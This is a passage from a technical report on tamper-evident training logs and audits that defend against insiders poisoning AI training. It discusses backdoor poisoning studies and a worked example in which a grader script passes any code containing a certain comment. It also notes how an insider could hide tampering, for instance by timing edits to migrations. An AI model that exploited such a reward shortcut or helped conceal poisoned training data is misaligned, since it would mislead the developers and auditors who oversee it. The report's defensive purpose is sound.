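If the job used the poisoned environment B, repeating its commands in the clean one should give at least one different response or score. The administrator could edit the recorded attempts and scores to fit the clean environment, but then repeating the update wouldn't produce the saved weights. The verifier therefore needs to repeat both the commands and the update. Running a grader program usually takes much less computation than generating an attempt, so the verifier may be able to recheck every score and randomly sample only the updates. Rechecking every score matters because Guo and colleagues needed only about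 200 poisoned samples, which random sampling could miss.

Many systems generate attempts on separate workers while training continues, so one update may combine attempts from several versions of the model, in whatever order they arrived. The training job has to record which version produced each attempt and the order in which the attempts arrived. Otherwise the verifier can't repeat even an honest run. The system in the Occamy-1.0 report records the versions.

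Outside tools are harder to deal with. If the model searched the web in March, the same search may give different results in September. The verifier can use the saved results, but the administrator could have fabricated them. The simplest solution, as with software packages, is to copy whatever the tools need into the environment. For a service that can't be copied, the developer would need the service to sign each response.

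### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's operating system can't read or change. The processor can also sign a report on what it started there. This is called remote attestation, and Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes how it works:

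1. The verifier sends a nonce, as in a timestamp request.
2. The processor hashes the program's starting code and configuration. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce with its own key, which the manufacturer has certified.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, compares the measurement with the approved one, and checks the nonce to rule out an old report.

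If the administrator replaces the loader, the measurement changes and the verifier can reject the run. The measurement covers only what the processor hashed at the start, so the loader has to hash each file it reads later and sign the list of hashes inside the protected area. For the example run, entry 3 would contain the approved measurement, and entry 7 would contain the processor's report and the signed list. The developer also has to control who can approve a new measurement, because an administrator with that power could approve a loader that signs a false list.

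A report shows which software started, but not whether that software is free of bugs. A loader with a faulty hash check would still match its approved measurement.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype along these lines that uses Intel's TDX. The prototype hashes everything that enters and leaves each stage of training, and signs the result with a key created inside the protected area. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through earlier stages. The records go into a modified version of Rekor. In preliminary tests, the prototype added less than 8% to the time taken to fine-tune two kinds of language model.

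Atlas is designed for companies that rent computers from a provider they don't trust. It assumes that the hardware works correctly and that whoever runs the log is honest. It doesn't try to defend against physical attacks, or against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. An AI developer with its own data centre can open the machines, so these assumptions don't hold if the developer as a whole is the adversary.

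TDX protects the main processor, but a large training job does most of its arithmetic on graphics processors. Spoczynski and colleagues say that supporting attestation for these remains difficult. NVIDIA's H100 offers a trusted environment, but Srivastava and colleagues note that it slows training and that extracting the attestation key from a single graphics processor would remove all the protection.

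*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that acts as a neutral observer and needs no special hardware. Users upload a model, a dataset and settings, but they can't run their own code. The platform trains the model by a fixed procedure, then hashes the inputs and outputs and signs the record. Creating the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

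This protects against the platform's users but not its operators. An administrator who controls the platform and its key could sign a false record, so a developer would gain little by running its own platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. The prototype supports only a few simple kinds of training, because custom code could bypass the record-keeping. It also accepts any dataset in the right format, even if the data are poisoned.

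### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince an auditor that it carried out a computation correctly, without revealing private data. The auditor doesn't have to trust the hardware or repeat the work. For a training log, the ideal proof would show that the weights in entry 7 came from running the registered code on the registered data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a proof very close to this. It refers to the hash of the starting model, a description of the training program and a commitment to the dataset. In the example run, these would come from entries 0, 3 and 1 respectively.

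Such proofs take far more computation than the training itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model, because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the last, and it often involves randomness.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the performance of earlier proof systems. In 2023, the first practical proofs of training covered only logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In 2024, a system called Kaizen could prove the training of an image network with 10.1 million parameters, but it took 882 seconds per training step. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps, the length of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, would take about six months.

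More recent work has reached models with up to 13 billion parameters by limiting the proofs to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves each step of this fine-tuning, including the calculation of the updates. Its proofs don't cover pretraining or fine-tuning that changes all the weights.

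In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. The proof does not cover any of the training steps. For 13 billion parameters, the proof takes 131 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, and checking it takes less than half a second. Liang and colleagues calculated these times by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic numbers. Committing to the weights takes about another half hour, but the trainer does it only once per model.

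The certificate proves a test result, although the title of Liang and colleagues' paper calls it a "proof of training". A model trained on the poisoned environment B would get an equally valid proof, and the auditor would see the backdoor only if the test text contained its trigger. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

A complete proof of the weight updates would cover only part of the example run. The trainer would also have to prove that the registered environments and grader, which are ordinary programs that run tests on code, produced the recorded responses and scores.

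### Which insiders each method stops

None of these methods exposes an employee who registers the poisoned environment under its true hash, because the log then matches the training. They are meant to detect false entries, which are mainly a risk from the administrator and the developer as a whole.

| Method | Employee | Administrator | Developer as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating random segments | Catches a false entry if a check finds an altered segment and the change exceeds the tolerance | The same, if someone else chooses and repeats the segments | The same, if an outsider does this on its own machines |
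| Attested hardware | Stops unregistered files from entering the job | Stops a replaced loader, if someone else approves the software | Does not stop a developer that can tamper with its own machines |
| Training platform like AIBoMGen | Stops false records | Stops them only if the administrator doesn't run the platform | Stops them only if an outsider runs the platform |
| Proof of training | Would stop false entries about the data | Would do the same | Would do the same, but full training of large models is too slow to prove |

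A developer should probably start with attested loaders, which can protect every run against the administrator. For its most important models, it should also have an outsider repeat random segments of training and recheck the recorded scores from reinforcement learning.

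## Monitoring the log and investigating a mismatch

A log can hold clear evidence of poisoning without anyone noticing. Entry 5 has valid signatures and a valid inclusion proof, and outside witnesses have signed a checkpoint that covers it, but none of these checks involves opening environment B. Valsorda calls an unmonitored log useless and compares it to backups that nobody restores.

People monitor certificate logs without being asked. Transparency.dev's *I Built a New Certificate Transparency Log in 2024* describes a demonstration log that neither Chrome nor Safari trusted. It was soon serving more than 300 gigabytes a day because several people had started to monitor it. A private training log doesn't attract outside monitors in this way, and most of its fields are hashes that outsiders can't interpret.

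### Who can read the log

Owners of datasets and environments can watch the log for versions they didn't make. A program can search new entries for each owner's name codes and email the owner about any matches, as the services gopherwatch and Source Spotter do for the Go checksum database. This doesn't help if the owner planted the poison, because the email goes only to that owner.

A security team outside the training organisation should therefore read the entries too. It needs its own access to the stored files and salts, so it can open what an entry refers to without asking the entry's author. It also needs the authority to delay a run, and a manager who isn't responsible for finishing the run on time.

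Software can automate routine monitoring. For Rekor, Sigstore recommends rekor-monitor, which now supports Rekor version 2. It checks that the log has remained append-only and can report entries signed under chosen identities. It can't detect whether a correctly signed environment is poisoned.

### Routine checks

The following schedule would suit a log that publishes a checkpoint every five minutes:

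| Check | How often | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the newest checkpoint with the last saved one, and check its age | Every five minutes | A rewritten log, or an old checkpoint passed off as new |
| Check the signers of each new entry and look for a known approver | When the entry arrives | Material that nobody reviewed |
| Download every entry, rebuild the tree and compare the roots | Daily | Old entries that changed after the monitors had read them |
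| Rehash the stored files and compare them with their entries | Before each run, and monthly for every model in use | Swapped, damaged or missing files |
| Look for gaps in runs, files and processor time | After each run | Material that nobody registered |
| Trigger a false alarm on purpose | Weekly | Alerts that reach nobody |

A daily rebuild is practical. *Maintenance on IPng's Halloumi and Lipase logs* (van Pelt, 2025) reports that one server checked about 130,000 entries per second. At that rate, a log with a million entries would take about eight seconds.

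The weekly false alarm exists because of failures like one at Cloudflare in July 2025. A storage problem and a software bug left one of its new certificate logs with missing tiles at 10:24 on 30 July. Cloudflare's monitor recorded the error 47 minutes later but didn't alert anyone, according to *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (Valenta, 2025). The company found out from outsiders the next day, after Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service called Cert Spotter, noticed the missing tiles.

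An entry without a known approver should be investigated quickly, though the cause may be innocent. In 2025, a Let's Encrypt developer accidentally released a version of the organisation's certificate software that included an unreviewed change, as jsha reports in *Deployed Unreviewed Boulder Code*. The team reviewed the change afterwards and found that it only removed unused code. A training team in the same position should review the unapproved material at once and not use the resulting model until the review is finished.

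### Missing entries

The log's own numbering doesn't show a gap when nobody writes an entry, so the monitor needs numbers from another system. The job scheduler, which assigns processors to jobs, can number every job it starts, and the log should contain an approval and a results entry for each. If the log covers jobs 411, 412 and 414, the monitor should ask what happened to job 413. The scheduler should also record cancelled jobs, so that the monitor can check whether a missing job was in fact cancelled.

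Within a run, the monitor compares counts. The loader for run 412 should report six items, which match entries 0 to 5. If the storage service recorded that the same job read seven items, one of them bypassed the loader. An administrator who controls the log, the scheduler and the storage records can make all three agree, so this comparison is reliable only if the systems are under separate control.

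Processor time provides another check on how much training took place. Suppose run 412 had 64 processors from 11:05 until 02:30, or 987 processor-hours. The list behind entry 7 shows 900 training steps, and a test on the same hardware finds that each step takes one processor-hour. Starting up, saving the weights and one recorded restart account for another 45 processor-hours. That leaves 42 unexplained, or about 4% of the total. This is normal if similar runs usually leave 3% to 5% unexplained. An unexplained 30% could include a whole extra phase of training.

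Small amounts of poisoned data, such as the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' experiment, don't show up this way. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 3.3 × 10^16 operations to process those tokens. A processor running at 400 trillion operations per second would finish in under 90 seconds. If the poisoned documents replace clean ones of the same length, they add no training time.

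An entry's claimed time can suggest that somebody held the entry back. If entry 5 has a claimed time of 10:20 but follows an entry with a claimed time of 14:00, the monitor should investigate why entry 5 was not logged earlier. Ayer (2026) argues in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* that entry timestamps can prove a certificate log added an entry late. Timestamps are weaker evidence in a training log, because the person or program that writes the entry also supplies its time.

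A quiet period in the log can also have an ordinary cause. In October 2025, Let's Encrypt's Twig log accepted no new certificates for about 2 hours and 18 minutes because an Amazon database it used for locking was down. McPherrin (2025) explains in *Let's Encrypt Twig Outage* that the lock prevents two copies of the log from signing inconsistent checkpoints, so stopping was safer. An investigator could check this explanation against Amazon's own record of the outage.

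### Telling an attack from a fault

Most known failures of certificate logs have been accidents. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 between 2016 and 2025, and attributes one to a security compromise and two to cosmic rays. Software design caused most of the rest. Accidents may make up a smaller share of failures in training logs, since an insider hiding poisoned data has a reason to alter a particular entry. Investigators therefore have to examine the details of each failure.

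DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log failed because a single bit in a hash was flipped. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter raised an alert because the root it had calculated from the first 65,569,149 entries didn't match the root the log had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) traces the mismatch to entry 65,562,066, whose hash wasn't in the tree. After DigiCert reported that a bit had shifted, Ayer flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn and found that one of the resulting hashes was in the tree and produced the signed root.

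If someone had swapped the certificate, about half of the hash's 256 bits would have differed. Nobody can feasibly make a certificate whose hash is one bit away from a chosen value, so the evidence rules out a substitution. It doesn't completely rule out sabotage by someone who could edit the tree, but O'Brien saw no evidence that DigiCert was at fault and noted that hardware faults or cosmic rays can flip bits (*Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, 2021). DigiCert couldn't repair the log, because it would have needed an entry that matched the wrong hash or a second signed root for the same tree size. Chrome retired the log on 21 July.

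A software bug led IPng Networks to retire its log halloumi2026h2 on 8 September 2025, about two weeks after launching the Halloumi logs. The "2026h2" in the name refers to the second half of 2026. Van Pelt (2025), in *Retire halloumi2026h2*, reports incorrect data in two entries, 4,357,956 and 4,552,365, and attributes it to a bug in Google's TesseraCT software. According to TesseraCT's release notes, the software mishandled submissions that involved a special certificate for signing drafts. Investigators can test an explanation like this by running the same version of the software on the same input and checking whether the error recurs. Signed roots already covered the wrong data, so IPng opened a replacement log and kept the old one as an archive.

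Let's Encrypt's Oak 2022 log could be repaired because its tree was correct and only the stored data was wrong. Some of that data went missing during a database migration in December 2021. When somebody resubmitted one of the affected certificates, the log did not detect the duplicate and added the certificate again with a new date. The old entry then pointed to the new data, so anyone who downloaded it got the wrong date. In *Oak 2022*, Gable (2022) found 370 such entries, which had gone unreported for more than three months.

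Most monitors had missed the problem because they read only new entries. Let's Encrypt's own monitor regularly resubmits old certificates to check whether the log matches them to their existing entries. When the log issued a new receipt instead, the monitor saved it and raised no alarm. These resubmissions probably created most of the duplicates.

To find the damage, Let's Encrypt searched about 160 million entries for dates out of order. The search took almost eight hours and produced 3,483 candidates. Let's Encrypt narrowed these to 370 by comparing them with Google's independent copy of the log, then restored the original data from that copy without having to change the tree. Gable points out that a dishonest log could do the same thing deliberately, by waiting until the monitors have read an entry and then giving everyone else false data. The daily rebuild is meant to catch this.

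These cases suggest some clues for a training log:

| Clue | Points towards a fault | Points towards an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The change itself | A flipped bit or a file that is cut short | A working file with one meaningful edit |
| What it affects | Unrelated items, or every item in an unusual format | One item that could incriminate somebody |
| Timing | During a crash, migration or update | When nobody was doing maintenance |
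| Repeating the conditions | The same error appears again | Nothing happens |

An insider who knows these clues can wait for the next migration before making a change, so none of them is conclusive.

### Why restoring a backup looks like tampering

Suppose the log's backup from 10:10 on 3 March contains entries 0 to 4. The disk fails at 10:40, after witnesses have signed the checkpoint for six entries, and staff restore the backup. The approval arrives at 11:00 and becomes the new entry 5. The log now has a second signed root for six entries. An auditor who holds the first root would see the same evidence if somebody had deleted environment B's entry on purpose.

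Ayer lists three cases of this in certificate logs. A botched recovery in 2017 led to inconsistent checkpoints. Similar results followed when one operator reused a log's key for a test log in 2016 and when another connected a test log to production storage in 2020.

Before restarting a restored log, staff should compare its size with the size recorded in the latest checkpoint held outside the company. If entries are missing, staff can ask the authors for them and add them in their original order. If this does not reproduce the original root exactly, staff should freeze the log and start another.

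Announcing risky maintenance in advance helps, because readers are more likely to believe a warning than an explanation given after an alarm. Before updating IPng's logs in December 2025, van Pelt told readers that IPng would take a snapshot, recheck each log afterwards, and say which period was lost if it had to restore the snapshot. But an insider could still use a planned restore to remove an entry, so every author who has a receipt from the lost period should check that their entry is back in the log.

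### Investigating environment B

At 06:00 on 14 September, a monitor reports that the stored copy of environment B doesn't match entry 5. The security team first preserves the evidence by saving the monitor's report, the files it downloaded, the log's current checkpoint, and the witnessed checkpoints from March that outsiders hold. It also copies the storage and login records and stops any automatic deletion of them. The log's administrator takes no part because they are a possible suspect. The team has not yet confirmed the mismatch or found its cause.

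The team then downloads the environment again on a different machine. The manifest and its salt still produce the hash in entry 5, which rules out a mistake with the salt. Of the 212 files listed in the manifest, 211 match. The exception is a script that runs the environment's tests.

Either the script or the log could have changed since March. Entry 5 has a valid inclusion proof for the witnessed checkpoint from that morning, so the entry is the original and the script has changed. If the proof had failed, the team would have had to investigate the log.

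The storage service keeps old versions, and one of them matches the manifest. That version reports that every test has passed whenever the code contains a certain comment, so a model could earn full marks by adding the comment without repairing anything. The newer version doesn't have this shortcut. The team can now say that the registered environment rewarded the wrong behaviour, and that the later change was a working edit rather than file damage. It can't yet say that anyone meant harm, since a programmer might have added the shortcut for debugging and forgotten it. Without the old version, the team would know that the script had changed but not what it used to do.

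According to the storage records, somebody uploaded the new script at 22:14 on 9 September from the account of the environment's author. The team lists who could have carried out each act:

| Act | Who could have done it | Evidence | Where the evidence stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the shortcut before 10:20 on 3 March | The author, the reviewer, any outside vendor, and every person or AI agent that could edit the files | The two signatures on entry 5 and the history of the files | Both signers may have missed the shortcut, and someone may have edited the history |
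| Replacing the script on 9 September | Anyone who could upload to that storage, and administrators who could use the author's account | Storage and login records | Someone may have stolen the author's login or altered the records |

The same person needn't have done both. A colleague may have discovered the shortcut in September and fixed it without registering a new version. The team should secure the records first, then ask about this before accusing anyone.

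The list behind entry 7 identifies the affected model checkpoints. Suppose the job saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and first used environment B at step 341. The checkpoints from steps 100, 200 and 300 were saved before the poison entered training, and the six from step 400 to step 900 were saved after. This relies on the list being accurate. A loader's signed report or rerunning a segment of training would provide independent evidence that it is.

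The team also searches the log by name code for other runs that used environment B, later models that started from an affected checkpoint, and datasets that an affected model generated. Other environments signed with the same two keys also need a new review.

A checkpoint trained on the poisoned environment may not have learned the behaviour. Since the team knows which comment to look for, it can give each checkpoint the same repair tasks and count how often the comment appears. If it appears often from step 400 onwards and almost never before, environment B is the likely cause. If it never appears, the script may have done no harm, or the model may add the comment only in situations the team didn't test.

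### The rewrite drill

At least twice a year, a trusted tester should try to rewrite a log and see who notices. The drill must use a separate log with the same software, monitors and witnesses but its own name, storage and key, because a second signed root for the real log would be permanent evidence of misbehaviour.

The head of security and an outside auditor approve a written plan beforehand, and the real log records a salted hash of it. The tester can then prove that the drill was authorised, and a real attacker can't later claim to have been running one. Nobody warns the staff who receive the alerts. The tester makes these attempts on different days:

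| Attempt | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Replace an entry, rebuild the tree and sign a new checkpoint | The witnesses refuse to sign, and the monitor reports a failed consistency check |
| Change the stored text of an old entry and leave the tree alone | The next daily rebuild reports a mismatch |
| Replace a harmless decoy file in storage | The next rehash reports a mismatch |
| Run a tiny job that reads an unregistered file without using the loader | The storage service's count is higher than the log's |
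| Restore yesterday's backup | The log refuses to start, because a later checkpoint exists elsewhere |

The auditor measures the time from each change until a person outside the log team responds to the alert, since an alert that nobody reads would repeat Cloudflare's problem. The staff then investigate without knowing who the tester is. If they repair the altered entry before saving a copy of it, they fail the drill even though the alarm worked.

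## Opening the log to outside auditors and what it costs

Internal monitoring can catch an employee, and often an administrator, who tampers with the log. But if the developer as an organization decides to tamper, it can ignore the alarms because it employs the monitors. Only outsiders can guard against that, and they can check only what the developer lets them see.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What an auditor can conclude | What the developer reveals | Insiders it guards against |
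|---|---|---|---|
| Published checkpoints | Nobody has rewritten entries that an earlier checkpoint covered | The log's size and growth | The administrator and the developer as a whole, for rewriting only |
| Entries with hashed contents | The required signatures and approvals exist, in the right order | The number of runs, datasets and environments, their dates, and how many keys sign them | Also an employee who skips review, and an administrator who invents reviewers |
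| Selected originals | The files match their entries, and what the files contain | The selected files | Also an employee who registered poison, if the auditor opens that file and recognises the poison |
| Re-execution of chosen segments | The logged material produced the recorded weights in those segments | The code, data and weights for those segments | Also an administrator or developer that logged one thing and trained on another |

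For run 412, an auditor with only the checkpoints learns that the log held six entries on 3 March and eight the next morning, and that the first six are unchanged, but not what any of the entries contain. Even this depends on outside witnesses having signed the checkpoints.

An auditor who can read the entries can rebuild the tree, check every signature and confirm that the approval came before the results. Entry 5 looks as ordinary as entry 4 because salted hashes hide the contents of both environments. But the auditor would notice an environment with only one signature or a team that keeps using emergency waivers. A signature from an invented reviewer passes the check, so the auditor should also pick some keys and ask to meet their owners.

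To open an entry, the developer hands over the original files and the salt, and the auditor recomputes the hash. Opening entry 5 in its current form means showing the whole manifest of environment B, which names all 212 files. A developer that wants to reveal less can arrange the manifest as a small Merkle tree with a separate salt for each file. It can then open the test script alone, with a proof of at most eight hashes. The author has to choose this format before registering the environment.

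The auditor should compute the hashes on a computer whose software the auditor controls, because a dishonest developer could rig its own computer to show a match for any file.

Re-execution reveals the most, because the auditor needs the code, the data and two copies of the weights for each segment. To guard against the developer as a whole, the auditor has to repeat the training on outside machines, so the weights have to leave the developer's premises. Attested hardware may offer a compromise, in which an approved checking program runs in a protected area on the developer's machines and releases only its result. Bicakci proposes a similar arrangement for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications, so that an outsider can verify which model and scoring rules the agency used without seeing either. But attested hardware is weak protection against a developer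 that can tamper with it.

A developer could reasonably show its auditor the log entries for every run, let the auditor inspect a sample of the original records every quarter, and reserve re-execution for its most important models.

### Drawing the sample after the commitment

An auditor who can't open everything has to open a sample. If the developer chooses the sample, it can leave out environment B. If it merely knows the sample in advance, it can register clean files at those positions. The auditor therefore has to draw the sample after the developer has fixed the log, as with the spot-checks on training segments:

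1. The two sides agree in writing on a date, the number of entries to open and the rule for choosing them.
2. The auditor picks a long random number, a, and gives the developer only its hash.
3. On the agreed date, outside witnesses sign the log's latest checkpoint, which has n entries and the root R.
4. The next day, both sides look up v, the hash of the first Bitcoin block after an agreed time, and the auditor reveals a.
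5. Both sides calculate which entries to open.

The calculation is:

seed = SHA-256(R ‖ v ‖ a)

position j = SHA-256(seed ‖ j) mod n

Here j counts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Real hashes are much larger, but if one were 347 and the log had eight entries, the remainder would be 3 and the auditor would open entry 3. The auditor skips repeats and continues until the sample is complete.

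The developer can't predict v when it commits to the log. The auditor can't change a after seeing v, because the developer already holds the hash of a. Even if the auditor secretly revealed a to the developer in advance, v would still make the sample unpredictable.

The written agreement has to close two loopholes. The developer might say it has lost a selected file and offer another, so any file it can't produce must count as a failure. It might also ask for a new draw because of a technical problem. If a sample has a 90% chance of exposing false records, a developer that can reject one sample faces only an 81% chance, because both draws would have to expose it.

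As with training segments, a random sample can easily miss a rare problem. If one of 100 million entries is false, a sample of 300 has a 0.0003% chance of including it. An auditor should therefore open every environment and grader when there are few enough to do so, and sample randomly only from large datasets.

Random sampling is a poor way to find poisoned documents. If a dataset of a billion documents contained 250 poisoned ones, which was enough for Souly and colleagues to create a backdoor, the auditor would have to open about 12 million documents for a 95% chance of including one, and would still have to recognise it. It makes more sense to let the auditor's software scan the whole dataset on the developer's premises. The auditor can then use the random sample to test whether the developer kept honest records.

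### What the log itself costs

Running the log is the cheap part of opening it to auditors. In *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, Valsorda puts the cost of Geomys's public certificate log at $10,000 a year, including hardware, data centre space and bandwidth, and thinks others could run one for less. The log runs on one server and took up 314 GiB (about 337 gigabytes) after compression in June 2026. Four processor cores and 2 gigabytes of memory are enough for such a log, and one person working office hours can probably keep it within its uptime target of 99%.

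A training log needs much less bandwidth than Geomys, which sends 400 to 800 megabits per second to readers all over the world. It may need better uptime than a 99% target, which allows nearly 22 hours of downtime in three months, because a training job has to wait during an outage, while a certificate authority can use another log.

Older certificate logs cost far more, although there is a public dispute about how much. Aas wrote in 2025 that the annual cloud costs of Let's Encrypt's logs were "approaching seven figures". Aas attributed the cost to the logs' relational databases, which held 7 to 10 terabytes for each six-month period and needed large machines with fast disks to keep up with readers.

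MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* disputes this figure. MerkleMap, which runs its own certificate database, calculates that storing 20 terabytes at Amazon's published rate for database storage costs $27,600 a year. It estimates that the whole database infrastructure would cost $100,000 to $200,000 on Amazon's cloud and under $20,000 on dedicated hardware. It also says Amazon's cloud division sponsors Let's Encrypt at a level that requires at least $500,000, and calls this a conflict of interest.

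MerkleMap is right that Aas gives no breakdown of the costs, but it treats Aas as blaming only storage, when Aas also mentioned the servers that answer readers' requests. MerkleMap also has a stake in the dispute, since it has refused to support the new kind of log. McPherrin expected Let's Encrypt's new logs to cost far less than the old ones, though perhaps more than Valsorda's estimate. For a training log, the dispute matters mainly as a reason to store the tree as plain files rather than in a large database.

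Suppose a developer makes 100 million entries of 200 bytes each. The rest is arithmetic:

- The entries take up 20 gigabytes, about a seventeenth of the space Geomys's log used.
- At the database rate that MerkleMap quotes, $0.115 per gigabyte per month, storing them costs about $28 a year.
- Two quantum-resistant signatures on each entry would add 484 gigabytes, which still fits on one drive.

Hashing the original files takes longer. At an assumed 2 gigabytes per second for one processor core, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about 139 core-hours. Published measurements are slower. Meiklejohn and colleagues' signing of Llama 3.1 405B works out to 1.2 gigabytes per second on a machine with 128 virtual processors, a rate at which a petabyte would take almost ten days. They signed a smaller, 14-gigabyte model at 10 gigabytes per second, or 28 hours for a petabyte. Reading the files from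 storage may well take longer than hashing them, so a developer should time both on its own system. The developer can hash most files as they arrive, but the monthly check of stored files hashes them again.

Keeping the originals costs more than keeping their hashes. At the same database rate, storing a petabyte would cost $1.38 million a year per copy, although Aas says object storage such as S3 costs significantly less than a database. The developer would probably keep one copy anyway, so the extra expense is for the outside copy and the long lock period.

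### What costs more than the log

The largest cost is probably the engineering. All data must reach the training cluster through the loader, including data from the quick scripts that researchers write for themselves. Banerjee and Aarne warn that such friction deters adoption, but they don't estimate the cost. The loader and the approval system have no standard price either, because most of the work depends on how a company's existing training software is built.

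Researchers also lose time waiting for reviews. If, for example, a developer registers 2,000 environments a year and each review takes half an hour, reviewing takes 1,000 hours, or more than half of one person's working year. Delaying runs could cost more than the reviewers' time if expensive processors sit idle. A developer can avoid much of this delay by letting authors register material while an earlier run is still going.

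An outside audit needs staff, a secure room and someone to supervise the auditors. Recent evaluations at OpenAI are the best available guide to the staff time, although they concern the behaviour of models rather than the integrity of training records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months if all six work full-time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the company's premises. Neither announcement gives a price, and a secure room has no known typical cost.

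Someone also has to pay the auditors. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will directly fund an evaluation by the consultancy Accenture, and is discussing pilots that nonprofits would fund themselves. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but that money covers much more than audits.

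Re-execution takes more processor time as the run gets larger. The example run saved its weights every 100 steps, so its 900 steps form nine segments of about 100 processor-hours each. Suppose the administrator logged a clean environment B but used the poisoned one in the last six segments. An auditor who repeats two random segments has a 92% chance of picking at least one of the six. This takes about 200 processor-hours, or a fifth of the original run. A large developer would save its weights more often relative to the length of the run, so each segment would be a smaller share of the total, but repeating a fifth of a far larger run could still take a great deal of processor time.

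Storing the saved weights until the auditor has chosen also becomes expensive for large models. At 4 bytes per parameter, 1,000 copies of a model with a trillion parameters take up 4 petabytes. A complete record would also include the gradients and the state of the training algorithm at every step, which Banerjee and Aarne expect to "create major storage bottlenecks".

### What laws and pledges require

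As of December 2026, neither the laws nor the voluntary pledges on AI audits appear to require tamper-evident training records, but they give some outsiders access that would be more useful if such records existed.

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million.

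Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor could still check the log by bringing in a witnessed root on paper and comparing it with the root their own computer calculates from the log, provided the developer allows that computer inside.

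The yearly audit covers the developer's compliance with its safety framework, a public document about how it manages catastrophic risks. The law's list of topics for the framework includes protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders, but not training records. The developer must follow whatever framework it publishes, so writing a training log into the framework would bring the log into the audit.

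The Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars an audit fee that depends on the result. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it might not rule out an auditor with other business ties to the developer. The public, the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general receive a redacted report.

California and New York have similar laws that don't require the audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement. Negotiators removed it after heavy industry lobbying, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports in *Show Your Work* (2026).

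The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents from companies that provide general-purpose models. The Commission can also request access to source code, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Providers must keep technical documentation that describes where the training data came from and how they filtered it, but this can be an ordinary document that they can edit later. Signatories to the Code of Practice must also give the EU's AI Office a description of all the security measures they have put in place, according to Delaney and colleagues. A developer could describe its log there, but the Code's requirement to guard against insiders doesn't specify a log.

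The White House accord that AI companies signed in late September 2026 is voluntary. According to CNBC, it encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The quoted wording does not specify what that auditor may see.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and that METR will publish its results. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, with which it has run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has objected in an open letter to evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess.

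OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what the assessors may see, which includes model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

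Another critic, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

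METR's assessment comes closest to an audit of training records. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes let METR sample saved weights and the model's recorded attempts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. They don't mention any commitment to those records before METR chooses its sample. Without one, METR couldn't rule out that somebody had edited the files before it arrived, even if it examined every file it received. Publishing a witnessed log checkpoint before the visit would remove much of that doubt with little effort, and OpenAI wouldn't have to show METR anything more.

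### Objections from developers

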